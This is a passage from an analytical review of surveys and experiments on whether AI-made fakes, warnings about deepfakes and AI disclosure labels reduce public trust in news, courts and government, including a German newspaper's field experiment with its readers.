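
Surveys of trust in institutions go back further and cover more countries than surveys of trust in news. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Valgarðsson, Jennings, Stoker and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, conducted between 1958 and 2019. In democracies, trust in parliament fell by about 9 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, and trust in governments and political parties generally declined too. But trust in the police rose by about 13 points, and trust in the courts and the civil service was stable or rising.

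Their data end before generative AI, so they are a useful baseline. Elected institutions were already losing trust in many democracies, so a further fall in trust in parliaments since 2022 would not need a new explanation. A fall in trust in courts or the police would be more surprising. Courts also rely on recordings and documents as evidence, so they are a sensible place to look for a direct effect of fakes on institutional trust.

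For the United States, AP-NORC has measured trust in information from federal agencies during three presidential terms. The percentages below are of people who trust it at least a moderate amount:

| | 2020 (Trump) | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |
| All adults | 50% | 48% | 44% |

AP-NORC reports that between 2024 and 2026 trust rose by 23 points among Republicans and fell by 31 among Democrats, and these swings largely cancelled out in the national figure. Supporters of both parties had access to the same AI tools, so a general loss of belief in information cannot explain why they moved in opposite directions. The change in the president's party easily explains the split. Democratic trust was also 15 points lower under Trump in 2026 than under Trump in 2020, and that part of the decline needs a further cause.

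Fortune (2026) suggests that President Trump's attempts to dismantle parts of the federal bureaucracy may have damaged confidence, particularly among Democrats. The pattern across sources supports a cause specific to government. *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (USAFacts, 2026) reports that the share of adults with high trust in information from federal agencies fell from 18% to 11% in two years, the largest drop among 15 sources. USAFacts is the non-profit organisation that paid for the survey. High trust in national newspapers has stayed between 18% and 20% in every AP-NORC survey since 2019, whereas we would expect it to have fallen too if people had become warier of information in general.

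SSRS found a similar pattern with different questions. The share with high confidence in federal statistics, such as the unemployment rate, fell from 27% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share with little or no confidence in the mass media stayed at 48%. Deepfakes of federal statistics are unlikely to explain the fall, because few people can have seen one.

Edelman, a public relations firm, runs a yearly survey in 28 countries. In its 2026 *Trust Barometer*, about seven in ten people were unwilling or hesitant to trust someone whose values, background or sources of information differed from their own. This finding is mainly about trust between people, though it suggests why institutions might lose one group's trust as they gain another's. Respondents were describing their attitude to difference, not to anything they had seen online.

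### How easily people think they can tell what is true

The theories in the last section predict a loss of confidence in evidence, which questions about trust in a named institution may not measure. Two of AP-NORC's questions come closer to measuring it.

One question asks Americans how easy it is to know whether information is true. The share of adults who found it easy was 31% in 2019, 41% in 2020, 36% in 2024 and 37% in 2026. The share who found it difficult fell from 47% in 2019 to 30% in 2020, and was 28% in both 2024 and 2026. Americans therefore report that telling true from false is about as easy as it was in 2020, before generative AI, and easier than in 2019.

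The question measures confidence, and people can overestimate their ability to spot fakes, as Köbis and colleagues' participants did. A steady 37% is therefore poor evidence that people can still judge what is true, though it is better evidence that most of them do not think it is hopeless to try.

Election information is an exception. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans who found it easy to know whether election information was true fell from 38% to 30%, and for candidates' statements it fell from 36% to 25%. Fakes may not be the cause, because the share who found it easy to learn how to register to vote also fell, from 71% to 63%, and AP-NORC recorded drops of 8 to 11 points on all six of its election questions. Americans were also paying less attention, which would make all of these tasks harder. In 2026, 41% followed elections and politics closely, compared with 52% in 2024,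 when there was a presidential race.

AP-NORC also asks how likely people are to consider information factual if they "have seen a photograph or video of it". The answers are the closest thing to trend data on trust in visual evidence.

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very likely | 34% | 33% | 29% |
| Moderately likely | 47% | 43% | 44% |
| Not too likely or not at all likely | 18% | 22% | 26% |

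The 5-point fall in the top row is within the margin of error for a difference between two of these polls, about 5.8 points. It is also smaller than the falls for some kinds of support that AI threatens much less. The share of respondents who were extremely or very likely to accept information because scientists had verified it fell from 63% to 49%, and the share for information based in data fell from 66% to 60%.

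The bottom row is harder to dismiss. The share of people whom a photograph or video would probably not convince rose by 8 points, more than chance would normally produce. The equivalent share rose by 5 points for verification by scientists and 2 for data, and did not rise for verification by an academic institution. It rose more only for verification by federal agencies, by 9 points, and that rise has an obvious political explanation, unlike the rise for photographs and video.

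This is the clearest sign in the American surveys of the change that Rini and Fallis expected, but it is a modest one. Nearly three-quarters of adults are still at least moderately likely to accept something because they have seen a picture of it. AP-NORC also asked about 11 kinds of support in both years, so one of them might stand out by chance. About half of the rise came before 2024. The rise may also be a correct response to the greater number of fakes, in which case it is not spillover. AP-NORC did not ask where the picture came from, so a person who has learned to doubt anonymous clips, but not footage from a broadcaster she knows, could reasonably have chosen an answer one step lower on the scale.

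### Worry about fakes

Much of the public discussion of AI and trust relies on surveys that measure worry, which give larger numbers. In the *Digital News Report 2026*, 62% of respondents across the markets the Reuters Institute surveyed were concerned about what is real and what is fake online, up 4 percentage points in a year.

Most of that worry is older than generative AI. The figure was already 54% in 2018, when the phrase "fake news" was widely used and few people had seen a deepfake. It has risen by 8 points since then, 4 of them between early 2025 and early 2026. Something seems to have changed in that last year, as with trust, and new video tools are a plausible cause of the increased worry.

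Worry and trust do not move together reliably, however:

- Between 2020 and 2021, worry rose by 2 points and trust in news also rose, by 6.
- Between 2023 and 2024, worry rose by 3 points and trust did not change.
- Between 2025 and 2026, worry rose by 4 points and trust fell by 3.

The first two of these results would be surprising if worry about fakes regularly led to distrust of news. Worried people may rely more on outlets they know, as some did early in the pandemic. Respondents may also be worried on behalf of others. Someone who is confident that she can spot a fake but thinks her neighbours cannot will say she is concerned, though her own trust in the news may not have changed.

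A further difficulty is that surveys that mention AI directly often ask people to predict its effects. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62% for news made entirely by people. More respondents expected AI to make news less trustworthy than expected it to make news more trustworthy.

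These strong preferences concern news made with AI, so they show distrust of synthetic content itself. A reader who disbelieves an AI-written article but trusts a reporter's article as much as before has lost no trust in genuine material. Spillover would occur if she began to doubt the reporter too, perhaps because she suspected that AI wrote that article.

Most Americans do not expect AI to make it harder to know what information about the government is true. In an AP-NORC poll, 34% thought it would become harder, 22% thought it would become easier, and 43% expected no difference. The share who think AI will do more to hurt society than to help rose from 44% in 2025 to 52% in 2026, while the share who find it easy to know what is true barely changed in the two years to 2026, going from 36% to 37%.

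## Experiments that show people fakes, warn them or label content as AI-made

Unlike polls, randomised experiments can isolate the effect of a fake, a warning or a label, but they do so under artificial conditions. Most of those below took place inside online surveys, and researchers usually measured trust minutes after showing people something they had not chosen to look at.

A loss of trust counts as spillover only if the researchers asked people to judge something genuine, such as a real photograph, an unlabelled article or journalism as a whole.

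### Showing people a fake

Much of this research builds on an experiment that Vaccari and Chadwick, two political communication researchers, published in 2020. They used a deepfake from the news site BuzzFeed in which Barack Obama appears to call Donald Trump an insulting name. About a third of the 2,005 British adults in the experiment watched a 4-second clip of the insult, and another third watched a 26-second version. The rest watched the full 70-second video, which goes on to show the comedian Jordan Peele impersonating Obama and ends with a warning about deepfakes. The researchers then asked everyone whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

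| Version | Answered "yes" | Answered "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video, which reveals the trick | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The two clips that kept the trick secret fooled no more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure. Unsure participants also had less trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick multiplied these two links together to estimate how much the deceptive clips lowered trust by making people uncertain:

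0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015

The trust question had four answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", so this is about a sixty-fifth of one step. The rest of the clips' effect was +0.005, indistinguishable from zero. In total, the deceptive clips changed trust by about a hundredth of a step compared with the full video.

This experiment is much better evidence that deepfakes cause uncertainty than that they lower trust in news, though later papers often cite it for the latter. It randomized which clip people saw but not whether they felt unsure, so some other trait could explain why unsure people were less trusting. Everyone also saw a deepfake, so the experiment had no comparison group that saw none. Lower trust in news on social media may also be a sensible response to finding a dubious clip there.

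Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024), in *After Deception*, studied how people respond when they find out that a fake has fooled them. They showed 951 Germans either a deepfake or a real news item, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. Participants then rated how credible they found audio-visual media in general, both before and after being told whether the item was real. Ratings fell among people who had seen a deepfake, in all three formats, but not among those who had seen real news.

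This is spillover, because learning about one fake lowered people's opinion of media in general. It also fits truth-default theory, which predicts that exposed fakes, not undetected ones, make people suspicious. In Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment, however, revealing the trick made people less uncertain. The two results are compatible, since an explanation can settle doubts about one video while raising doubts about others.

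In Weikmann and colleagues' experiment, people in both groups became less confident that they could tell real media from fake. Perhaps the reveal reminded even those who had seen real news that they had been guessing. This loss of confidence might be healthy, because people badly overestimate their ability to spot deepfakes.

Experiments that show a single fake don't reflect people's worry about large numbers of them. *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian, 2024) varied how many false headlines people saw. In two experiments, 2,735 Americans each rated the accuracy of about 18 headlines, of which between 3 (17%) and 15 (83%) were false. The more false headlines people saw, the less they trusted the news afterwards, but they did not rate the headlines as any less accurate. Their ability to tell true headlines from false ones did not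 change either, although they became more confident in it.

Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian changed their interpretation between draft and publication. The title of their 2023 draft ended with "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment", which became "Fuels Overconfidence" in the published version. The distinction matters because participants became more negative about "the news" without becoming more doubtful of any particular story. Similarly, in the Reuters Institute's polls, trust in "most news" fell much further than trust in individual brands.

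These headlines were ordinary false news, so the experiment is relevant to synthetic content only if AI increases the share of false news that people see. An increase from 17% to 83% is also far larger than a typical reader is likely to see. In *A Beacon of Trustworthiness in a Sea of Disinformation*, Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that disinformation makes up 1% to 6% of the information the average person consumes in the United States and Europe.

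Seeing more fakes may even make people less sceptical. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes five experiments by Reed Orchinik of MIT and his colleagues, with nearly 5,500 participants. People who repeatedly saw outlandish claims became more likely to believe ambiguous ones, probably because those seemed reasonable by comparison. If AI fills social media with absurd pictures, some viewers might therefore become more willing to believe a fake that is only slightly odd.

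More recent experimenters have studied how deepfakes affect the genuine news around them. In an online experiment, Miotto, Priante and Li (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found that people normally considered news from reliable sources more credible and shared it more. This advantage shrank when a plausible deepfake was present, and shrank further when the deepfake was labelled. The advantage could have shrunk because reliable sources lost credibility, which would be spillover, or because other sources gained it. For example, a label on one post might make an unlabelled post from a poor source look more believable.

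Deepfakes can also damage politicians' reputations, even among viewers who realise the videos are fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports this finding from a study that followed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults over a week in 2021. In one deepfake, the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appears to deliver an extreme anti-immigrant speech. This harm is serious, but it isn't evidence that viewers came to doubt genuine footage.

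All these experiments probably understate how convincing a fake can now be. Vaccari and Chadwick's video was crude by current standards, and Obama's insult was so out of character that half the participants rejected it. But if truth-default theory is right, better fakes would not necessarily cause more spillover. Weikmann (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, cites research from 2021 and 2023 suggesting that most visual disinformation at the time needed no advanced technology such as AI.

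### Warning people about fakes

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) gave some participants a short warning about deepfakes before a political video and compared them with participants who had no warning. According to Dobber and colleagues, warned participants distrusted real videos as well as manipulated ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) explain in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that this tends to happen because viewers who cannot tell real videos from fake ones can only respond to a warning by doubting both.

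Hoes and colleagues (2024) found the same problem when they tested the usual measures against misinformation (fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation) on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each measure lowered belief in true statements as well as false ones. They then tried redesigned versions, including one that taught people to look for political bias instead of sorting stories into true and false. People did slightly better at telling true statements from false ones with these versions, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

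Both results are consistent with people still believing some information. In a 2023 experiment that Dobber and colleagues describe, Hameleers found that people who had read warnings rated accurate information lower than a comparison group did. Their average rating was still 3.95 on a 7-point scale, almost exactly the midpoint. They seem to have become unsure about true information, which is still a problem, but they did not reject it.

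Dobber and colleagues tested whether news coverage of AI has a similar effect. They expected it to help journalism, because readers who became unsure what was real might turn to reporters who check facts. In June 2023, they randomly assigned 658 Dutch adults to read one of six articles. The control article was about older workers. The other five were about generative AI, and each took a different approach: one was neutral, one emphasised the benefits, one emphasised what people could lose, one played down the dangers and one raised alarm about them.

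The researchers then measured trust in journalism on a 7-point scale, where the SD was 1.20. Compared with the control group:

- Trust was 0.44 points lower among people who read the alarming article, or 0.37 SD.
- Trust was 0.35 points lower among people who read about potential losses, or 0.29 SD.
- The other three articles had no clear effect.

The alarming article lowered its readers' trust in journalism, but none of the articles measurably changed how certain people were about whether four news pictures were real, so uncertainty cannot easily explain the loss. People who read the alarming article were also no more eager to use journalistic sources. The article gave them no evidence that reporters had become less reliable, so the loss of trust is a fairly clear case of spillover.

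The size of the effect is much less certain. With about 110 people in each group, the true effect of the alarming article could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.75 points. The researchers also made 30 comparisons, testing five articles against the control group on six outcomes. Two of these were significant at the usual 5% threshold, where one or two would be expected by chance. Those two involved the most negative articles, which is somewhat reassuring, although the researchers had predicted that trust would rise.

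Trust was not significantly lower after the alarming article than after the neutral article about AI, so the experiment does not establish that the alarming tone caused the loss. People may also have disliked the alarming article and rated journalism lower for publishing it.

News coverage of misinformation can have the effect that Dobber and colleagues expected. In two experiments reported in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, Thorson (2024) found that stories about misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news. Most of the coverage she analysed explicitly blamed social media, which may explain the difference. Readers who are told that misinformation is on social media have a reason to prefer other sources, whereas a general warning that AI can fake anything could apply to newspapers too.

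More specific warnings also seem to do less damage to trust in real images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested short tips that pointed people to particular visual flaws in AI-made images. The tips helped people spot deepfakes without making them more suspicious of real pictures. However, participants judged the images without any headline or political message that might sway them. Such tips also stop working when image generators no longer produce the flaws they describe.

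Dobber and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of "inoculation", in which people see a warning along with a small dose of the deception. On average, inoculation improved people's assessment of real information and their ability to tell real from false information, each by 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the pooled studies warned people about a specific claim and then tested them on that topic, so they do not show that general warnings have the same effect.

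General warnings are particularly harmful when fakes are rare. Suppose 5% of the items a reader sees are false, which is near the top of the range Dobber and colleagues cite, and a warning makes her 10 percentage points less likely to believe any item. Out of 1,000 items, she will reject 95 more genuine ones and believe 5 fewer false ones. To reduce her total mistakes, the warning would have to lower her belief in false items more than 19 times as much as her belief in genuine ones.

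Very few general warnings could do that, although such warnings may still be worthwhile where fakes are common or a single mistake could cause serious harm. For everyday news, it makes more sense to give people specific advice or tell them which sources to rely on.

### Labelling content as AI-made

Unlike a general warning, a label applies to one item, so readers could in principle discount that item and trust everything else as before.

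Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Readers rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". Readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without human supervision.

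The result for human-written headlines is the most worrying, because if a platform's detection software wrongly labels a reporter's article as AI-made, readers will trust it less.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) provides some of the best evidence on labels because its participants were a random sample of the British population instead of volunteers from an online panel. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. Half of them saw a note at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.096 points on a 4-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy.

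The label did not increase people's general concern about misinformation either. The estimated change was −0.014 on a 5-point scale, and an increase of more than about a tenth of a point is unlikely. This is encouraging, but worry about fakes is not a reliable guide to trust in news. Wang and colleagues did not ask about trust in the BBC or in other articles, so we don't know whether the label would have damaged that trust.

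Some participants read a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points among them, compared with 0.24 points among those who didn't read the explanation. The label may therefore have surprised people who knew little about AI. Many more people have used chatbots since 2024, so the effect could be smaller now.

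Other experiments with text have had mixed results. Toff and Simon found that readers trusted news less when it had an AI label, even though they rated it as accurate and fair. They also found that trust fell less when the article's sources were listed. Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues note that in some studies people considered AI-written news more credible than human-written news.

The amount of detail in a disclosure might also matter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed paragraph about how the newsroom had used AI. Trust was about the same with one line as with none. It was lower with the detailed paragraph, but only for lifestyle news, where it averaged 9.2 out of 15, compared with 9.9 for no disclosure. Trust in political articles barely changed.

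This experiment had only 40 participants, recruited around a research institute, and the researchers excluded six who had not noticed or read a disclosure, leaving 16 in the one-line group and 18 in the detailed group. When the detailed version described heavy use of AI, 4 of the 18 chose to subscribe to the fictional outlet, compared with half of all participants when there was no disclosure. That result would have changed a lot if a few people had chosen differently. The sessions without disclosures always came first, so tiredness or boredom could explain some of the later fall.

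Participants checked an article's sources more often when it had a disclosure. This may not reflect distrust, because in interviews they mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking. About two-thirds preferred the detailed disclosure, although it was the version that lowered trust.

### What labels do to unlabelled content

Labelling some images seems to make people trust unlabelled ones slightly more. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in April 2025, six with genuine photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. The control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labelled "AI-generated" or "Misleading", depending on the group. Participants then judged whether the events shown had happened.

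Labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 SD, which was the right response. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.05 SD, about a fifth as much. This is the opposite of spillover, and it is welcome for genuine photographs. But half of the AI images had no label, so people who take a missing label as a sign of authenticity will also be easier to fool. No platform can label every AI-made image, because taking a screenshot can remove the hidden data that identifies it.

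Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar mistake in a survey of 1,354 people. They varied whether a news post was true and whether its picture was AI-made. Labels had three effects:

- People were less likely to believe false claims that came with AI-made pictures, as intended.
- They were more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures.
- They were less likely to believe true claims that came with labelled AI pictures.

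Participants treated the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it only identifies the picture as AI-made. If a charity illustrated an accurate report on a flood with an AI-made image, readers could therefore doubt that the flood happened. An old photograph with a false caption would seem more credible because it has no label.

In a recent experiment by Lin and Zhang, AI labels lowered the credibility of accurate science posts and raised that of false ones, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*. Among participants with very negative views of AI, the labels hurt the credibility of accurate posts more and still raised that of false posts, but by less. This conflicts with Altay and Gilardi's finding that labels lower belief in true and false headlines alike. Lin and Zhang's result should probably be treated as an exception until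 other researchers replicate it.

The size of these side effects now matters in practice. Koltermann (2026) wrote in June, in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, that the EU's AI Act would require platforms to label certain kinds of AI-made content from August 2026. Pawelczyk and colleagues' results suggest that these labels are unlikely to make Europeans doubt genuine photographs, though they may make unlabelled fakes more convincing. Miotto and colleagues' finding that labelled deepfakes shrink the advantage of reliable news is a reason for some caution. The labels may mainly help unlabelled posts from poor sources, which would fit the other results.

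### How long the effects last, and whether warnings do more harm than fakes

Researchers know very little about how long any lost trust lasts. Dobber and colleagues measured trust during the same survey that showed people the article, and the average participant finished in 13 minutes. Truth-default theory implies that such effects should fade, because people return to believing what others tell them once the reason for suspicion has passed. The effects might build up instead if people keep seeing warnings. To find out, experimenters need to follow the same people over time, as one newspaper did with its own readers.

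Polls provide a rough check on the initial loss of 0.37 SD of trust among Dobber and colleagues' participants. If 40% of people trust the news, trust follows a bell curve, and everyone permanently lost that much trust after reading one alarming article about AI, the figure would drop to about 27%. Newspapers published many such articles between 2023 and 2025, yet the Reuters Institute's average stayed at 40%. The effect therefore probably fades quickly or is much smaller outside the laboratory.

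It is also hard to tell whether warnings damage trust more than fakes do, because few researchers have compared the two directly using the same measure of trust. There is better evidence of spillover from warnings and exposed fakes than from fakes that go unnoticed. Several teams have found that warnings lower belief in true information, whereas Vaccari and Chadwick's undisclosed deepfake had almost no overall effect on trust. For people who rarely see fakes, frequent general warnings therefore probably do more to lower trust in accurate news than fakes do.

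Fakes can ruin a reputation or help a criminal steal money without changing anyone's trust in the news, and some warnings prevent this, so warnings don't necessarily do more harm overall. Any trust lost to warnings about deepfakes also counts towards the attributable decline. This is less true of trust lost to the measures Hoes and colleagues tested, because fact-checks and lessons about false news were common before generative AI and would have continued without it.

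## A newspaper's field experiment with its own readers

Most of these researchers recorded only what people said. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, also tracked what people did for months afterwards. They worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. Reminding readers how hard AI-made pictures are to spot made them trust the newspaper slightly less, but they also read it slightly more and cancelled fewer subscriptions.

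Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, had the idea while reading about deepfakes before the 2024 American election. beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* quotes him as reasoning that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable".

### Two picture quizzes

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited people to take a short quiz, by email to subscribers and through a pop-up window shown to 1% of visitors to its website. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers. A computer randomly assigned each person to one of two versions:

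- The treated group saw three pairs of pictures, each with one real photograph and one AI-made image. For each pair, they said whether the left picture, the right picture, both or neither came from AI.
- The control group saw three pairs of real photographs and said which countries they showed.

Both groups spent about four minutes answering questions about news pictures, so any later difference between the groups should come from the AI puzzle and not from taking a quiz.

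The treated group got 28% of their answers right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. About 36% got all three pairs wrong and about 2% got all three right. The control group got 88% right. The treated group rated their quiz's difficulty 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the control group rated theirs 1.5.

### More worry, less trust and more visits

After the quiz, the researchers asked participants how problematic it is that realistic disinformation is now easy to create and spread. The control group averaged 5.50 on a scale from 0 to 6. The treated group averaged 0.22 points (0.31 SD) higher, a large effect given that the control group was already within half a point of the maximum.

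The effects on trust were much smaller. People rated six outlets and platforms from 0 to 3:

| | Trust in the control group | Effect of the AI quiz | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.06 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.05 |
| *Bild* (a tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −0.06 |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −0.07 |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −0.04 |
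| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −0.06 |

With such a large sample, none of these falls is likely to be due to chance, but they are tiny. The drop in the newspaper's rating is the same as if about one reader in 50 had lowered their rating by one step.

The abstract of the working paper by Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) reports that trust fell by 0.1 SD, while the July 2026 version reports about 0.05 SD. Both figures probably describe the same data. The researchers also combined the six ratings into an index, which fell by 0.037 points. Index scores vary less from person to person than ratings of a single outlet such as *Bild*, so the SD of the index is only 0.397 and the fall equals 0.09 SD. The 0.05 SD figure is the better guide to how much trust a typical outlet lost.

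Both figures are far below the 0.37 SD that Dobber and colleagues found after an alarming article about AI. Readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* already rated it highly, which left plenty of room for ratings to fall, so the high starting point cannot explain why the drop was so small. Ratings of *Bild* and Instagram started well below the top of the scale and fell by about as much in SD terms. The quiz was a milder treatment than the article, which may explain part of the difference. Dobber and colleagues' experiment was also much smaller, and small experiments that find a clear effect often overstate its size.

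The researchers could match survey answers to records of visits and subscriptions for about 6,000 participants. They compared how much each person's daily visits changed, from the three weeks before the quiz to the days after it, between the two groups. Over the first three days, the AI quiz added 0.114 visits a day to an average of 4.69. This is an increase of about 2.5%, or roughly one extra visit for every three treated readers over the three days. The true increase could plausibly be from 0.3% to 4.6%.

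The effect then faded. It averaged 1.5% over the first two weeks, and by days 16 to 20 the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

For subscriptions, by contrast, the gap between the groups grew over time. Two months after the quiz, the treated group's retention rate was 0.4 percentage points higher than the control group's, a difference that could be due to chance. After five months it was 1.2 points higher. Roughly 4% of the control group had cancelled by then, compared with just under 3% of the treated group. Campante and colleagues describe this as cutting cancellations by about a third. The difference amounts to about 37 subscriptions, and its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 points.

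The change in reading habits faded within three weeks, but the difference in cancellations grew afterwards, which is a little odd. Perhaps some readers decided early on to keep the newspaper, but this only affected cancellations when their subscriptions came up for renewal. The gap may also have grown partly by chance.

### Why a newspaper can lose trust and gain readers

Campante and colleagues explain their results with a simple economic model. In the model, readers want to know the truth, and each outlet gives them a signal, which is a report somewhere near the truth. The model measures the noise in this signal as a variance (the average squared error). The noisier an outlet's signal, the less people want to read that outlet.

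Generative AI adds noise to every outlet's signal, because fakes can reach newspapers as well as social media feeds. Without verification, the noise rises by Δ. A newspaper that verifies its material keeps some fakes out, so its noise rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as verification improves.

Suppose a newspaper's noise is 2 and a social media feed's is 4, and AI then adds 4 to the feed's noise, raising it to 8. If the newspaper catches most fakes and its α is 0.25, AI adds only 1 to its noise, raising it to 3. The newspaper is now less reliable, so a reader is right to trust it a little less. But the feed has worsened much more, and the gap between them has grown from 2 to 5.

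To turn noise into demand, we can assume that the reader weights each source in inverse proportion to its noise, which is the most accurate way to combine two independent estimates. With only two sources:

newspaper's share of her attention = feed's noise ÷ (newspaper's noise + feed's noise)

| | Newspaper's noise | Feed's noise | Newspaper's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| After AI, newspaper verifies well (α = 0.25) | 3 | 8 | 73% |
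| After AI, newspaper verifies a little (α = 0.5) | 4 | 8 | 67% |
| After AI, newspaper does not verify (α = 1) | 6 | 8 | 57% |

The newspaper loses trust in all three of the later cases, but it gains readers only if it verifies well enough, which with these numbers means an α below 0.5. Campante and colleagues similarly conclude that demand grows only for "sufficiently" trustworthy sources. An outlet that was more reliable than its rivals but cannot catch fakes will lose much of its advantage.

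In an extended version of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on verification. Outlets that were already good spend more and can then charge higher prices. The experiment does not support the prediction about prices, because the amount participants said they would pay for a subscription did not measurably change.

The trust ratings fit the rest of the model fairly well. The newspaper's average rating fell by less than 1%, while the ratings for Instagram and *Bild* fell by about 6% and the rating for X fell by about 12%. Readers therefore came to trust the newspaper more relative to most of the alternatives. The fit is poorer among the roughly 6,000 people whose visits the researchers tracked. Their trust in X and TikTok did not clearly change, and their trust in the public broadcasters, which also check their material, fell by about twice as much as their trust in the newspaper.

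In the model, AI makes the newspaper less reliable, but in the experiment the newspaper was equally reliable for both groups. The quiz also contained no evidence of a mistake by its journalists, so the fall in trust looks like spillover. However, a reader who has just failed to spot three fakes might sensibly conclude that a picture editor could miss one too, and a 0.019-point drop in trust does not seem excessive.

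Campante and colleagues found some evidence against two other possible reasons why people came back, that they had enjoyed the puzzle or become curious about AI. The increase was the same when the researchers left out visits to the newspaper's surveys, and treated readers clicked on no more articles about AI than the control group did. Treated readers didn't read more sport either, which we might expect if they had just got into the habit of opening the website. Among readers who had previously shown little interest in politics, visits to political and economic news rose by about 8%.

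Gratitude is harder to rule out, because the newspaper had just taught these readers something useful about fakes, and they may have rewarded it for that without thinking any less of its competitors. If so, other news organisations would benefit from the spread of AI-made pictures only if they also taught their readers about them.

### Loyal readers and an interested newspaper

The participants were unusually attached to the newspaper. Nearly all paid for it, about half were 60 or older, and their average trust in it was 2.91 out of 3. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people treat a source they already trust, but not about how people who distrust every newspaper would respond to the same quiz. They might give up on news altogether. For the same reason, the experiment cannot test amplification.

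Participants also knew that some of the pictures in the quiz came from AI, which made it closer to a warning than to a deepfake in a news feed. The results may therefore not apply to people who see fakes without realizing they are fake.

One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, is a data scientist at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which has a commercial interest in the result. The newspaper has advertised with the slogan "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." Campante and colleagues estimate that the higher retention would be worth €456,000 a year to it. However, the other three researchers work at universities, and they could hardly have obtained the subscription records without someone at the newspaper.

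The team also registered a plan before the experiment began, which limits how far anyone could have adjusted the analysis to suit the newspaper. The plan, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), listed trust, concern, browsing and subscriptions as outcomes, but did not specify over how many days the team would count visits. The widely quoted 2.5% increase comes from the shortest of the four periods they later reported, which also has the largest effect. The increase was smaller but still visible over five and ten days, so the choice of period affects the size of the result more than its direction.

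The evidence on which readers responded most is weaker. Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, an article for a publishers' trade body, reports that people who struggled with the AI quiz kept their confidence in the newspaper, visited it 4% more and would pay 3.5% more for it. In the 2026 version, visits over five days rose by 2.6% among people who found their quiz hard and 0.5% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finding the quiz hard was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The team had also said in its plan that it could not predict the direction of such differences in response.

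A second experiment should give much more precise estimates. In September and October 2025, the same team and newspaper randomly split about 150,000 subscribers into three groups, according to their registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). One group received an emailed article with a quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another received an unrelated article, and the third received no email. The July 2026 version of the earlier paper does not include results from this experiment. The registration lists browsing and subscriptions as outcomes, so the experiment may show whether the gain in readers is real, but not whether trust falls at the same time.

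### No effect in 2026

In February 2026, about a year after the quizzes, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people. This time they found no effect on concern about misinformation (−0.02 SD, compared with +0.31 SD in 2025). The sample was much smaller, but the estimate was precise enough to make an effect even half as large as the first one very unlikely.

The null result is much less informative about trust. Average trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was 2.997 out of 3 in this sample, so practically everyone gave it the top rating. The estimates for Instagram, TikTok and *Bild* were too imprecise to rule out falls like those of 2025.

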